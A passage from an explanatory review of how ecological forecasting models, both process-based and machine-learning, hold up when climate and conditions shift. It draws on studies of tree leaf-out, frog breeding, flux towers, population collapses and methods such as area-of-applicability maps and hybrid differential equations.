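so the best possible predictions, E[Y|X], vary less than the dates themselves. A standard deviation half that of the observations is what a sound forecast would have if the weather explained a quarter of the variance. By the same reasoning, the biophysical model's predictions varied too much after 2000, since they varied more than the real dates. There are no egg-laying records from before 2000 in the study, so nobody can tell which model did better in those years.

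The biophysical model also got some details wrong. It consistently predicted that frogs would emerge later at shadier ponds, where snow lasts longer, but the order in which frogs actually emerged across the ponds had no clear relationship with shade. The model was also too sensitive to small differences in elevation, so the researchers had to give every pond the same elevation before testing the model.

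Drought is one factor the biophysical model leaves out. Frogs may emerge in a warm, dry spring but wait for rain to fill the ponds before they lay. Klinges and colleagues found that the model's errors were related to drought, though excluding severe drought years lowered its RMSE only from 8.95 to 8.88 days. Drought had a larger effect on the apparent trend. An earlier analysis of the same ponds, which ended soon after the dry springs of 2016 and 2017, had concluded that egg-laying was getting later. With five more years of data, it appears to be getting earlier by 1.6 days a decade. The random forest had rainfall among its inputs, so it could learn some of drought's effect from the dry years. The biophysical model's rules for emergence don't connect rain to egg-laying, so its errors would grow if dry springs became common.

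### The right mechanism or few parameters?

M1 might do well under warming because buds do accumulate warmth, or just because having only four parameters limits how closely it can fit chance patterns in past data. The Swiss results provide some evidence on both possibilities.

Simplicity clearly explains part of the process-based models' robustness to warming. These models, with 3 to 11 parameters, and the linear regression, with 2, all had lower errors in the warmer years than on the random split. Every version of PhenoFormer and all the tree-based models had higher errors in the warmer years. The regression contains no mechanism, so its robustness must come from its simple form.

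Thermal time, a simpler process-based model with three parameters, accumulates warmth as M1 does but ignores day length. Its error was 0.2 days lower than the regression's on the random split and 0.4 days lower in the warmer years. M1, with one more parameter, lowered the error by a further 0.3 days in those years. Among the process-based models, the number of parameters was a poor predictor of error, since a model with nine and one with three both had errors of 9.1 days. The most detailed model, with 11 parameters and three stages of dormancy, had the largest error, at 9.9 days. It had also been the worst process-based model on the random split, so its poor performance was not specific to warming. Sainte Fare Garnot and colleagues think its parameters may have been too hard to estimate.

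Biologists understand the colouring of leaves in autumn much less well than they understand spring timing. The process-based models for autumn were about as simple as those for spring, mostly with three to six parameters, but they barely beat the average date even on the random split, where conditions were familiar. The best of them had an error of 13.6 days on that split, compared with 12.6 for both PhenoFormer and boosted trees. In the warmer years, the best process-based model had an error of 13.9 days, PhenoFormer 13.6 and boosted trees at least 14.9, and all of them had an R² below zero. The process-based models' simple form kept them from losing as much accuracy as the trees, but without a good mechanism they predicted poorly in both tests.

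So M1's success in spring probably depends on both, but that does not make its mechanism complete. Wegner, Sainte Fare Garnot and colleagues report in *SwissPhenocam* that even process-based models' best parameters drift over time. If M1 described everything that controls leaf-out, the same four values should fit every decade, apart from chance variation. Low error is also weak evidence of a correct mechanism, since Hufkens (2018) found little or no difference in error among 20 models of spring phenology. Some researchers now combine the approaches, as van Bree, Marcos and Athanasiadis do for fruit trees in *Hybrid Phenology Modeling for Predicting Temperature Effects on Tree Dormancy*.

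The most important omission from M1 may be winter cold. Buds of many trees need a period of chilling before they respond fully to spring warmth. The omission would not have mattered much in the Swiss data. PhenoFormer gave most weight to weather between about day 50 and day 150, which Sainte Fare Garnot and colleagues take as a sign that the trees were getting enough cold. Researchers disagree about whether that is changing. According to Gao (2024), field studies suggest that reduced chilling has already slowed the advance of spring, while other researchers argue that the apparent slowdown comes from the way temperature sensitivity is calculated. Wenden, Mariadassou and Vitasse reported at a European Geosciences Union (EGU) meeting that models with strictly separate chilling and warming phases may no longer be adequate for cherry flowering as the climate warms (abstract in EGU's *Plant and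 animal phenology under the pressure of climate change*, 2026).

The alternating model, another of the eight in the Swiss comparison, shows what is at stake. It ignores day length but makes the warmth that a bud needs depend on the number of cold days C it has had:

F* = a + b exp(cC), with c below zero.

With a = 100, b = 500 and c = −0.03, a bud that has had 100 cold days needs 125 units of warmth. In the earlier example, without the day-length term, it reaches leaf-out on 20 April. If milder winters reduce the cold days to 70, the bud needs 161 units, and one degree of spring warming brings leaf-out forward by only about two days, instead of the nine that a model without chilling predicts. In the warm Swiss test years, the alternating model's error was within 0.1 days of M1's, so a forecaster could not have used those years to choose between the two models.

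## Which kinds of change do the damage?

Suppose an ecologist uses temperature and rainfall to predict how much carbon a forest takes up. Next summer could be hotter than any in the record. It could be both hot and dry, when the record includes hot summers and dry summers but none that were both. The forest could take up less carbon than before in the same weather because beetles have thinned the trees. Or the forest could burn down and grow back as shrubland.

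The first two of those summers, with new input values and a new combination of familiar values, are examples of covariate shift. The third, in which the relationship between inputs and response changes, is an example of conditional shift. The fourth brings an abrupt transition with no precedent in the record, which usually involves both kinds of shift. Most field tests mix these changes. The sardine models, for example, were tested during the Pacific heatwave, when the water was unusually warm and the fish had also begun to behave differently in water of ordinary temperature.

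### Telling the shifts apart at 207 flux towers

Fries and colleagues measured covariate shift and conditional shift separately. From 2015 to 2022, their 207 towers recorded hourly evapotranspiration (the water that leaves through plants, soil and wet surfaces), photosynthesis and net carbon exchange. The models had 13 inputs, including air temperature, sunlight, the dryness of the air, vegetation type and satellite measures of greenness.

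In the mildest test, models train on the years up to 2018 and predict 2019 to 2022 at the same towers. Another test holds back 40 randomly chosen towers, and the last holds back the 40 with the highest average temperature.

To measure covariate shift, Fries and colleagues trained a boosted-tree classifier to distinguish training inputs from test inputs. If the two sets had the same distribution, its accuracy would be no better than chance. Accuracy was lowest when the test inputs came from later years, higher for new sites, and highest for the warmest sites. But the classifier can use any difference between the inputs, including differences that don't matter for the forecast. Several inputs describe clear-sky sunlight, which depends on latitude, so some of its accuracy may have come from identifying individual sites by their location.

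Conditional shift is harder to measure, because a model's error can rise on test data simply because difficult conditions are more common there. Fries and colleagues therefore reweighted the test data to resemble the training data. If s(x) is the probability the classifier gives that a point with inputs x comes from the test set, the point's weight is

w(x) = (1 − s(x)) / s(x).

A point judged 80% likely to be test data gets a weight of (1 − 0.8)/0.8 = 0.25, and one judged 20% likely gets a weight of 4. Up to a constant factor, these weights estimate how many times as common the conditions x were in the training data as in the test data.

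A training set might have 80 mild hours and 20 hot ones, and a test set 20 mild hours and 80 hot ones. Weighting each mild test hour by 4 and each hot one by 0.25 restores the training mix. If a model's squared error is 1 in mild hours and 4 in hot hours in both sets, its RMSE is 1.26 in training and 1.84 on the unweighted test data. Weighting brings the test RMSE back to 1.26, so all of the increase came from covariate shift. If the squared error in mild hours had also risen to 1.5 in the test set, the weighted RMSE would be 1.41, and the remaining 12% increase over training would count as conditional shift.

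Fries and colleagues found these increases in weighted RMSE, using boosted trees as the model:

| Quantity predicted | Later years | New sites | Warmest sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evapotranspiration | 14% | 8% | 21% |
| Photosynthesis | 14% | 17% | 2% |
| Net carbon exchange | 9% | 9% | 3% |

The sites with the largest covariate shift did not always have the largest conditional shift. The warmest sites had the most unfamiliar inputs, but their conditional shift was the largest only for evapotranspiration and was the smallest for both carbon measures. Error also rose by 9% to 14% in later years at the same towers, where the inputs had barely changed.

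These percentages are rough. When Fries and colleagues instead compared errors over the conditions that both sets shared, the increases at the warmest sites became 8% for photosynthesis and 7% for net carbon exchange. Both methods give little or no weight to the most unfamiliar test conditions, because the training data contain almost nothing to compare them with. The weighted error also rises if the test sites are noisier. Because the training data were split at random, the model was probably trained on hours close to the ones used to measure its training error, which would make that error too low and the apparent shift too large.

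### Which models coped

Fries and colleagues scored each model separately at every site or, in the later-years test, for every year at each site. The table gives the typical hourly error for evapotranspiration (the median RMSE), then the error at a bad site (the 90th percentile), both in hundredths of a millimetre per hour. CORAL, MMD and Group DRO are neural networks trained with methods designed for distribution shift. CORAL and MMD are meant to reduce the effect of differences between input distributions, while Group DRO focuses on the training sites with the largest errors.

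| Model | Later years | New sites | Warmest sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 4.0 / 6.7 | 4.7 / 7.5 | 5.6 / 8.4 |
| Ordinary neural network | 3.9 / 6.5 | 4.9 / 7.3 | 5.8 / 9.0 |
| CORAL | 4.0 / 6.4 | 5.0 / 7.6 | 5.7 / 9.0 |
| Group DRO | 3.9 / 6.6 | 4.7 / 7.8 | 6.5 / 10 |
| Linear regression | 6.0 / 8.1 | 6.1 / 8.6 | 7.5 / 10 |
| MMD | 9.3 / 13 | 6.6 / 12 | 8.8 / 14 |
| Constant prediction | 9.3 / 13 | 9.5 / 14 | 11 / 16 |

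XGBoost and the ordinary neural network beat linear regression in every test. XGBoost's typical error was 33% lower than the regression's in later years, 23% lower at new sites and 25% lower at the warmest sites. Its advantage was therefore smaller at new sites, but it didn't shrink further when those sites were also the warmest.

This is a much better result than tree-based models had for Swiss leaf-out, where they did worse than a regression with one input after less than 1 °C of warming. One likely reason is that the flux data are hourly. Cool sites still have hot afternoons, so a model trained there has probably been trained on most of the hourly temperatures that occur at sites that are warmer on average, though in different proportions.

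The four best models had similar median errors in the two milder tests, but they differed more at the sites they predicted poorly. At the warmest sites, the 90th-percentile error was 8.4 for the best model and about 10 for the fourth-best. The difference was larger for weekly averages. Group DRO, a method meant to protect against the worst case in training, had a median weekly error of 3.0 at the warmest sites, close to XGBoost's 2.5. But its 90th-percentile error was 7.3, compared with 4.4 for XGBoost, and was worse than the 6.6 from predicting the same value everywhere.

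None of the models predicted differences between years at the same site well. In the later-years test, the 90th-percentile error for these differences was 0.86 for XGBoost, 0.82 for the constant prediction and 0.76 for linear regression. Each site had at most four test years, so the ranking is unreliable. Still, XGBoost's accurate hourly predictions would have been almost no help to an ecologist who wants to know whether a forest will lose more water next year than this year.

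For photosynthesis and net carbon exchange, the flexible models again clearly outperformed linear regression. At the warmest sites, XGBoost's median errors were 3.0 and 2.9 micromoles of carbon dioxide per square metre per second, compared with 4.6 and 4.5 for the regression. XGBoost's error for photosynthesis was lower at the warmest sites than at the randomly chosen new ones, where it was 3.5. But the constant prediction's error also fell, from 6.9 to 5.4, which suggests that photosynthesis varied less at the warm sites. XGBoost's error was 51% of the constant prediction's at the random sites and 56% at the warmest. MMD was among the best models for both carbon measures but did poorly on evapotranspiration, so its ranking depends on what it has to predict.

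### New values and new combinations

In a simulation, researchers can change the range of the inputs without changing the response to them, or change only how the inputs are correlated. Chen and colleagues did both in 2023 when they compared regression with random forests, using 1,000 training points. They shifted one input by up to six times its training range and varied the correlation between two inputs from −0.9 to 0.9.

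New input values did more harm than new correlations, especially to the forests. When the training inputs were at most moderately correlated, the regression's error doubled once an input had shifted by about 0.6 of its training range, and the forest's error doubled at about 0.3. When the training inputs were highly correlated, the errors doubled at about 0.4 and 0.2, respectively. Even a shift of 0.2 is large, since it applied to every test point. A sample of 1,000 values from a normal distribution spans about 6.5 standard deviations, so 0.2 of the range is about 1.3 standard deviations.

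A change in the correlation between inputs, called collinearity shift, can hurt even a regression with exactly the right form. Suppose two inputs each have mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation ρ in the training data and ρ′ in the new conditions. With n observations and noise variance v, the expected squared error from estimating the two slopes is roughly

(v/n) × 2(1 − ρρ′)/(1 − ρ²).

When two inputs rise and fall together, the data determine the sum of their slopes well but leave the difference uncertain. This uncertainty hardly affects predictions until the inputs start to move apart. Consider a linear regression fitted to n observations with noise variance v, where the two inputs are standardized and have a correlation ρ of 0.9. Error in the estimated slopes adds 2v/n to the expected squared prediction error if the correlation does not change, 10.5v/n if the inputs become uncorrelated,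 and 19v/n if their correlation becomes −0.9.

More data solve this particular problem. With v = 1 and 50 observations, the reversal in correlation raises the error from 0.04 to 0.38, but with 5,000 observations the error after the reversal is only 0.004. However, the formula assumes that the inputs have linear, additive effects, and a flexible model does not make that assumption.

Suppose a plant's density is 2 in cool, dry places, 5 in hot, dry places and 4 in cool, wet places, and the survey includes no hot, wet places. An additive model predicts 5 + 4 − 2 = 7 for hot, wet places. A tree that separates hot places from the rest by temperature alone predicts 5. If the effects of heat and moisture add together, the additive model is right. If a fungus kills most of the plants where it is both hot and wet, so that the true density is 3, the tree is closer. The ecologist could not work out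 which prediction to trust by collecting more observations from the other three kinds of place.

*Predicting to new environments* (Zurell, Elith and Schröder, 2012) tested this with a simulated species that was most common at intermediate temperatures and became more common with woodland cover. A GAM and boosted trees were each fitted to 1,000 samples. Both models recovered the true response when the samples covered every combination of temperature and woodland. When the samples covered the full range of each variable but missed some combinations, the GAM continued its fitted trend, while the boosted trees repeated the value from the last sampled conditions. The boosted trees' predictions were inaccurate where woodland was dense, particularly at temperatures above or below the optimum.

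Each of the boosted trees had only one split, so the model left out interactions, but this did not protect it. The usual plots of the fitted response did not reveal the problem either, because they vary one input while holding the others at their average, and the model predicted reasonably well at average conditions.

Zurell and colleagues then fitted the same two methods to records of black grouse in Switzerland, with six environmental inputs. The two maps for 2001 looked similar, but under a scenario with 7.7 °C of warming by 2100 they differed substantially, mainly where conditions fell outside the sample. The researchers found the GAM's response more plausible because it declined gradually towards the bird's physiological limits. This is ecologically reasonable, but they had no observations to check it against. They also warn against reading the result as general advice to use GAMs.

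New combinations are also very common. Dividing each of six inputs into five classes gives 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, far more than the number of sites in most surveys. Many of those combinations may not exist anywhere today, because climate variables tend to change together.

### Drivers that nobody measured

Fries and colleagues attribute the conditional shift at the flux towers to missing drivers such as soil and understorey plants. As with the smelt and the clams, the mechanism may not have changed.

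Suppose evapotranspiration E depends on the dryness of the air D and on soil wetness S:

E = 0.2 × S × D.

The ecologist has measured D but not S. If S averaged 0.6 at every value of D during the training years, the best prediction of E from D alone is 0.12D. If a long drought then lowers the average S to 0.3, the best prediction becomes 0.06D. The underlying equation has not changed, but in data on D and E alone, the response to dry air appears to have halved.

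To see why flexibility does not help, recall that the squared error in new conditions consists of the scatter v_Q and the squared gap between the prediction and the average response m_Q. A sufficiently flexible model with unlimited data predicts m_P, the average response in training, so its expected squared error is

E_Q[v_Q(X)] + E_Q[(m_Q(X) − m_P(X))²].

The second term doesn't depend on the number of observations or the flexibility of the model. At D = 20, the model predicts 2.4 when the true value is 1.2. A hundred times as much data from the wetter years would make the estimated slope ten times more precise, but the forecast would still be 2.4. Fitting a straight line would have produced the same error, because the true relationship was linear in both periods.

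Data from a different kind of year would help only partly. If half the training data came from the drought, the model would learn a slope of 0.09, which is too low for wet soil and too high for dry soil. The ecologist needs to measure S or a proxy for it.

Missing drivers do not always appear as conditional shift, though. Fries and colleagues say that net carbon exchange depends more on unmeasured processes than the other two quantities do, yet its weighted error increased the least in the later-years test. This is probably because those processes already varied a great deal within the training data. If a hidden driver varies as much in the later years as in the training data, the error is high in both periods but does not rise.

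This also complicates the advice to use only inputs that cause the response. *When Shift Happens* (2025) uses hidden drivers to explain two surprising findings: ordinary training often does as well as methods designed for distribution shift, and it works better with all the available inputs than with the causal ones alone. An input with no effect of its own can still carry information about a hidden driver. For example, satellite greenness may indicate how dry the soil is. The paper proves that when hidden drivers shift, a model has to learn relationships specific to each environment as well as those that hold everywhere. The flux results fit this explanation, since none of the three methods designed for distribution shift consistently beat the ordinary neural network. But the link between greenness and soil dryness can break, as with elevation and temperature, for example if farmers start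 to irrigate or change their crop.

Forecasters can sometimes infer a hidden driver from its effects if they know enough about the mechanism. *Predicting an unobserved driver of regime shifts in social-ecological systems* (Rathore, Buckner and colleagues, 2026) simulated a population under slowly increasing harvest that nobody recorded, such as illegal fishing. Its model combined the correct equation for growth and harvest with neural networks that estimated the missing harvest rate. The true rate rose from 0 to 4. The estimates had a typical error of 1.11 when the model used only noisy population counts, and 0.23 when it also used a measure of the environmental fluctuations affecting the population. Without that measure, bad weather and heavy harvest are hard to tell apart, since both reduce the population.

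The same model generally forecast abundance better than ARIMA or a purely data-driven neural network at one and five steps ahead. However, the forecasts started at three fixed points, one in each regime, and extended at most 15 steps, so they provide little evidence that the method can forecast the collapse itself.

### Transitions without a precedent

In *Limits to ecological forecasting*, Lapeyrolerie and Boettiger (2023) tested forecasts of abrupt transitions. They trained ARIMA and four kinds of neural network (three recurrent networks and a transformer) on simulated populations. They also fitted the equations used in the simulations to the same data, which shows roughly how accurate a forecast could be.

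One of their populations grows logistically while a consumer grazes it, at a rate set by h. With their parameters and no noise, the population is in balance when

N(1 − N) = hN²/(0.01 + N²).

Over the 250 steps of training data, h rises from 0.15 to 0.24 and the balance point declines from 0.82 to 0.61. Extending that decline in a straight line gives a population of about 0.40 at step 500. But when h reaches 0.26, at around step 295, the upper balance point disappears and the population falls towards 0.04. The rise in h is steady throughout, and nothing in the training data resembles this fall.

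Only the model with the true equations predicted the collapse. The transformer and one of the recurrent networks more or less repeated the last observed value, missing even the gradual decline. Another recurrent network, the GRU, gave a range wide enough to include the collapsed state, which represented the uncertainty better but was not very informative. Even the model with the true equations needed some prior information about its parameters, because many different values fit the data before the collapse.

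Average scores can hide this kind of failure. In a second simulation, the populations of a host insect and its parasitoid began to cycle, and the cycles slowly grew. Only the model with the true equations predicted this growth. But it overestimated the size of the cycles at first, and most of the neural networks had better average CRPS, so a forecaster choosing by that score would have rejected it.

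The networks did much better when their training data included a transition. In the third simulation, h stayed constant and random fluctuations eventually pushed the population into the lower state. After training on a single series with such a collapse, all four networks predicted sharp shifts between the two states and scored about as well as the true equations. Lapeyrolerie and Boettiger take this as evidence that machine learning can represent a wider range of behaviour than classical statistical models. This task was easier, though, because the networks had to predict repeats of the same system from the same starting point. A lake manager with records from other lakes would have to assume that those lakes behave like the one at risk.

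*Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (Zhai, Grebogi and Lai, 2026) found that one flexible method can predict a collapse with no collapse in its training data. The study simulated a food chain of a resource, a consumer and a predator, in which the predator dies out if the resource's carrying capacity K exceeds about 0.99976. It trained models on K = 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, with K itself as an input, then tested them at K = 1. The transformers predicted continuing oscillations in every trial, even after extensive tuning. A reservoir computer, a recurrent network with fixed random connections that learns only its output weights, predicted the collapse.

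The reservoir computer needed the driver as an input, at three levels, so it does not solve the problem of hidden drivers. It also needed 1,000 to 10,000 data points, at about 50 per cycle. For an animal population with a ten-year cycle, that would take at least two centuries of records. Zhai and colleagues add that no method can predict the exact timing of a collapse or the state that follows it from data that contain neither.

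The training data contain a warning that a transition is approaching, although they do not show where the population will settle. As the grazed population nears its threshold, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances. At the start of the training data, 36% of a disturbance remains after one step, and by the end 76% remains. The population's variance is σ²/(1 − φ²), where φ is that fraction and σ² is the variance of the random shocks, so it roughly doubles from about 1.1σ² to 2.3σ².

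For this narrower task, Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems*, trained a neural network on about 3.7 million simulated examples to estimate how close a system is to its threshold. The network detected coming transitions earlier and more accurately than standard warning signs such as rising variance. The paper describes the problem as fundamentally different from ordinary regression because the dynamics change between the period a model observes and the period it has to predict. Some transitions give much less warning. A sudden shock can push a population out of a stable state, or the environment can change faster than the population can adjust, without the gradual slowdown in recovery that the usual indicators detect.

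## Can flexible models be made reliable under change?

Ecologists have tried three main ways of making flexible models safer under change. They withhold forecasts for unfamiliar conditions, update the model as observations arrive, or write known biology into it. (Domain adaptation, a fourth, brought the network for Swiss leaf-out dates only slightly closer to the process-based model.)

### Withholding forecasts for unfamiliar conditions

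Forecasters often judge a random forest's uncertainty by the spread among its trees' predictions, but this spread doesn't show when inputs have moved outside the training data. The trees' predictions level off beyond that data, so the spread stays the same however far the inputs move. Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, proposed measuring how far new conditions are from the training data and withholding predictions beyond a limit. They call the part of the map within the limit the area of applicability.

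The calculation first rescales each input to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the training data, then multiplies it by its importance in the fitted model. The next step finds the distance d from the new point to the nearest training point and divides it by d̄, the average distance between all pairs of training points. The result is the dissimilarity index,

DI = d/d̄.

Suppose temperature has an importance of 3, rainfall has an importance of 1, and the training points are on average 4 units apart. A new site is 1 standard deviation warmer and 0.5 standard deviations wetter than its nearest training site. Its weighted distance from that site is √(3² + 0.5²) = 3.04, and dividing by 4 gives a dissimilarity index (DI) of 0.76. Another site is 0.5 standard deviations warmer and 1 standard deviation wetter than its nearest training site, so its distance is √(1.5² + 1²) = 1.80 and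 its DI is 0.45. The second site has a lower DI because it differs mainly in rainfall, which the model relies on less.

To set the limit, the analyst calculates the DI from each training point to the nearest training point in a different cross-validation fold, removes the outliers and takes the largest remaining value. Outliers are values more than 1.5 times the interquartile range above the upper quartile. If the quartiles are 0.20 and 0.36, everything above 0.36 + 1.5 × 0.16 = 0.60 is an outlier. If the largest remaining value is 0.58, the site with a DI of 0.76 is outside the area of applicability and the one with 0.45 is inside. Outliers aside, cross-validation never tested the model on a point as isolated as the first site, so its error estimate does not apply there.

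Meyer and Pebesma tested the method on 972 simulated mapping tasks in Europe, using random forests trained on 25 to 100 sites. On average, the true error matched the cross-validation error inside the area of applicability but was much larger outside it. In one example with 50 sites, cross-validation gave an error of 0.08 on a response that ran from 0 to 1. The true error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.44 outside. Over the whole map it was 0.10, which implies that only about 3% of the map was outside, so the large errors there barely affected the average.

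The index is less useful for ranking predictions within the area. When Meyer and Pebesma used it to estimate the error at each location there, the estimates explained on average only 21% of the variation in the true error. One reason may be that the index uses only the nearest training point, so a site close to one isolated record gets the same DI as a site equally close to one of many similar records. Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2024), in *Estimation of local training data point densities*, suggest also counting the training points within the threshold distance. In their simulations, predictions tended to be better where the count was higher.

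The area of applicability also depends on how the analyst cross-validates. Meyer and Pebesma simulated 500 sites in 50 tight clusters. Random folds gave an error of 0.019 and a small area, because most test points closely resembled a training point. Holding out whole clusters gave an error of 0.036 and a much larger area. Both estimates were roughly right within their own areas, where the true errors were 0.022 and 0.046, so readers need the error estimate to interpret a map of the area.

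Meyer, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models*, show how to choose cross-validation folds that suit the prediction task. They predicted plant species richness across South America from clustered vegetation plots. With random folds, a random forest with 11 inputs had an RMSE of 24.2 species. When they chose folds so that test plots were about as far from the training plots as the rest of the continent is, the RMSE rose to 33.3. Using those folds to select inputs reduced the number of inputs to five and the RMSE to 32.0. With random folds, the smaller model had an RMSE of 24.3, so the benefit would not have been visible. The improvement is probably slightly overstated, because they used the same folds to select the inputs and test the model.

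#### The Shape metric

Shape is a similar metric designed for species distribution models. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, as Hsieh's outlier test did, but measures it to the nearest training point instead of the mean. It then divides this distance by the training points' average distance from their centre and expresses the result as a percentage.

For two normally distributed inputs with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.9, A is about 1.25. A new point at (2, 2) whose nearest training point is (1.5, 1.5) has a distance of 0.51 and a Shape value of 41%. Unlike that point, a new point at (2, 0) combines the inputs in an unusual way. If its nearest training point is (1, 0.5), it has a distance of 3.36 and a Shape value of 269%.

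Unlike the area of applicability, Shape does not depend on the fitted model or the cross-validation folds, so an analyst who averages several models needs only one map of unfamiliar conditions. The analyst also has to choose the threshold. In a test with 760 simulated species and six algorithms, including a GLM, a GAM and a random forest, low thresholds suited species with narrow niches and high thresholds those with broad niches. This is hard to apply to a real species, because the analyst is often trying to find out how broad its niche is.

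The same test compared Shape with five other metrics, including the area of applicability. Setting predicted suitability to zero wherever a metric flagged the conditions as too unfamiliar roughly halved the average error, from 0.248 to 0.119. Shape did best most often, but only with a well-chosen threshold. Much of the gain probably occurred because the simulated niches were limited in every direction, so zero was usually a good guess far from the data.

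Setting suitability to zero is different from withholding a forecast, because a conservation planner would read a zero as a prediction that the species will be absent and a blank as unknown. The zero could be badly wrong for a species moving into newly warm places. R-bloggers' *Navigating Challenges in Spatial Machine Learning* (2026) advises modellers to mask locations outside the area of applicability, or at least to communicate them clearly.

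#### Familiar inputs with a changed response

Neither metric can detect conditional shift, because both are calculated from the new inputs and the old training data, without any new values of the response. A metric based on temperature would not have flagged the forecasts for the cooler southern waters where sardine became scarcer during the Pacific heatwave, because the training data included similar temperatures. Meyer and Pebesma acknowledge that applying a model to a new place assumes that the learned relationships still hold there.

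The metrics can also reject good forecasts. For example, boosted trees can stay accurate slightly beyond the range of their data near a species' optimum. Meyer and Pebesma therefore treat a high DI as a sign that the error is unknown, not necessarily large. Under strong warming, the flagged area could cover much of a map, leaving the planner with reliable forecasts for very little of it.

Other summaries of the inputs may be no better at revealing a changed relationship between inputs and outcomes. *Concept drift of simple forecast models as a diagnostic* (2025) compared the 1950s with the 2000s to see where the errors of simple atmospheric forecasts had changed. Those changes were almost unrelated to changes in the variability of air pressure, with a correlation of 0.077. Comparing forecasts with outcomes is more direct, and most of the methods surveyed in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*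 (2026) do this by monitoring a model's performance over time. Forecasters can also use those outcomes to update the model.

### Updating the model as observations arrive

The simplest way to update a model is to refit it to the whole record every time new data arrive. This works well if relationships are stable, but after a change the old data can outweigh the new for years. A moving window solves that problem by dropping the oldest observations as it adds new ones, but the model is then fitted to less data.

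Suppose the average response under fixed conditions rises by δ a year, because of some driver nobody has measured. A forecaster predicts h years ahead using the average of the last w years. With noise variance v, the expected squared error, leaving out the noise in the new observation, is

δ²[h + (w − 1)/2]² + v/w.

The table gives this error for v = 1.

| Window | One year ahead, no drift | One year ahead, δ = 0.1 | 75 years ahead, δ = 0.1 |
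|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.33 | 0.37 | 58 |
| 5 years | 0.20 | 0.29 | 59 |
| 20 years | 0.05 | 1.15 | 71 |

The 20-year window has a quarter of the five-year window's error when there is no drift, but about four times its error when drift is slow. To choose well between them, the forecaster has to estimate the rate of change, and a few noisy years of data may not be enough.

A short training window can also leave out rare events. If severe droughts come every eight years or so, a five-year window will often contain none, leaving the model with no severe drought to learn from. Keeping older data doesn't always help, however. Sardine forecasts got slightly worse when the researchers extended the training record back to 1980. Two years after an abrupt change, such as an invasion, a ten-year window still contains eight years of data from the old regime, but a model fitted only to the two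 new years may be too unreliable to use. *When to Retrain after Drift* (2026) proposes a test of whether enough data have accumulated since a change.

Continual learning updates an existing neural network instead of fitting a new one. If the network trains only on the latest data, its weights can move so far that it loses what it had learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. One remedy is replay, which keeps a store of old examples and mixes them with the new ones. Another, elastic weight consolidation, adds the penalty

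λ Σ Fᵢ(θ′ᵢ − θᵢ)²,

where θᵢ is an old weight, θ′ᵢ its new value and Fᵢ a measure of how much the old predictions depended on it. Suppose a weight was 2 and the new data alone would set it to 4. If the loss on the new data is (θ′ − 4)² and λF = 3, the updated weight is 2.5, only a quarter of the way. This protects the network if the old conditions return and slows it down if they never do.

#### What EcoCast was tested against

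Akande and Gidado (2025), in *EcoCast*, designed a transformer for this kind of updating. It takes 12 months of satellite and weather data for each cell of a grid covering Africa, with cells about 11 km wide, and predicts where birds will occur the following month. They trained it on data from 2016 to 2021, adjusted it on 2022 and tested it on 2023, with five species, including the African grey parrot and the northern ground-hornbill.

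EcoCast had an average F1 score of 0.65, compared with 0.31 for a random forest, the only baseline. (F1 combines the share of predicted presences that are correct with the share of real presences that the model finds, and 1 is perfect.) Akande and Gidado describe the random forest's environmental inputs as static, while EcoCast had a year of monthly conditions, so EcoCast's higher score may be due to better information as much as to a better model.

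EcoCast was not compared with a persistence baseline, which assumes that species remain where they were recorded before. Akande and Gidado point out that, for resident species, presence in one month strongly predicts presence in the next, so a map of records from last month or the same month a year earlier might have done well. Most models submitted to the lake contest failed to beat a similarly simple baseline, a calendar average. EcoCast's score is good evidence that it beat this random forest, but weak evidence that its forecasts would improve on what a ranger already knows.

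The test also left out continual learning. Akande and Gidado describe replay and elastic weight consolidation as part of the design, but in the evaluation they started from the model's earlier weights and retrained it on all the data available up to each point. The result therefore doesn't show whether EcoCast would forget an old regime or lag behind a new one.

#### Why updating suits short horizons

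EcoCast uses observed conditions instead of climate scenarios, and preliminary weather data arrive within about five days. Forecasters can therefore correct a wrong monthly forecast within weeks. They can't correct a forecast for 2100 in time, because people will have planted the forests or chosen the reserves before the outcomes are known.

As the last column of the table shows, drift after the forecast is issued accounts for almost all the error at 75 years. Even perfect knowledge of today's relationship would leave a squared error of 56. The forecaster could estimate the drift and extend it, but the forecast would then depend on the same trend continuing for 75 years. Updating the model can still improve a long projection by improving its starting point, but there are no observations yet of relationships that will only arise later.

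### Combining known equations with neural networks

A neural differential equation uses a network to learn how fast a system changes:

du/dt = NN(u),

where u might be the abundances of several species. A universal differential equation adds terms that the ecologist already knows:

du/dt = g(u) + NN(u).

For a kelp forest, g could describe how kelp grows, while the network learns how much sea urchins eat. Training adjusts the network until the solution of the whole equation follows the observed populations. The discrete-time version works the same way but predicts the change from one year or month to the next.

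Supporters of these hybrids hope the network will add flexibility where there are data and the known terms will constrain predictions where there are none. A small example shows how this can work or fail. Suppose a population grows at a rate of 0.30 a year at 10 °C, the only temperature in the training data. The known term puts growth at 0.04 per degree, or 0.40 at 10 °C, which is 0.10 too high. The network learns a correction of −0.10, so the hybrid fits the data perfectly. At 15 °C, the hybrid applies the same correction and predicts 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50, while a plain network that has learned only the rate at 10 °C still predicts 0.30.

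If the true rate at 15 °C is 0.45, the known term was roughly right. After five years of exponential growth, the hybrid overestimates the population by 28%, while the plain network predicts less than half the true number. But if the species suffers in the heat and its true rate is 0.20, the hybrid's forecast is 4.5 times too high and the plain network's is only 1.6 times too high. We can't tell from the record at 10 °C which case is true, because the network's correction hides the error in the known term.

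#### Competing species in a changing environment

Arroyo-Esquivel and Litchman (2023), in *Using neural ordinary differential equations to predict complex ecological dynamics*, simulated communities of 10 or 40 species that competed for one resource while the temperature fluctuated. They trained the models on 10, 30 or 50 time steps and compared errors ten steps ahead. Neural differential equations had about the same average error as ARIMA, and the hybrid, whose known term was the species' death rate, did worse than both.

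The known term was correct, since the simulation used the same death rate, but Arroyo-Esquivel and Litchman suggest that it biased the network towards declining populations. So a correct term can make a forecast worse if training does not balance it with the missing terms.

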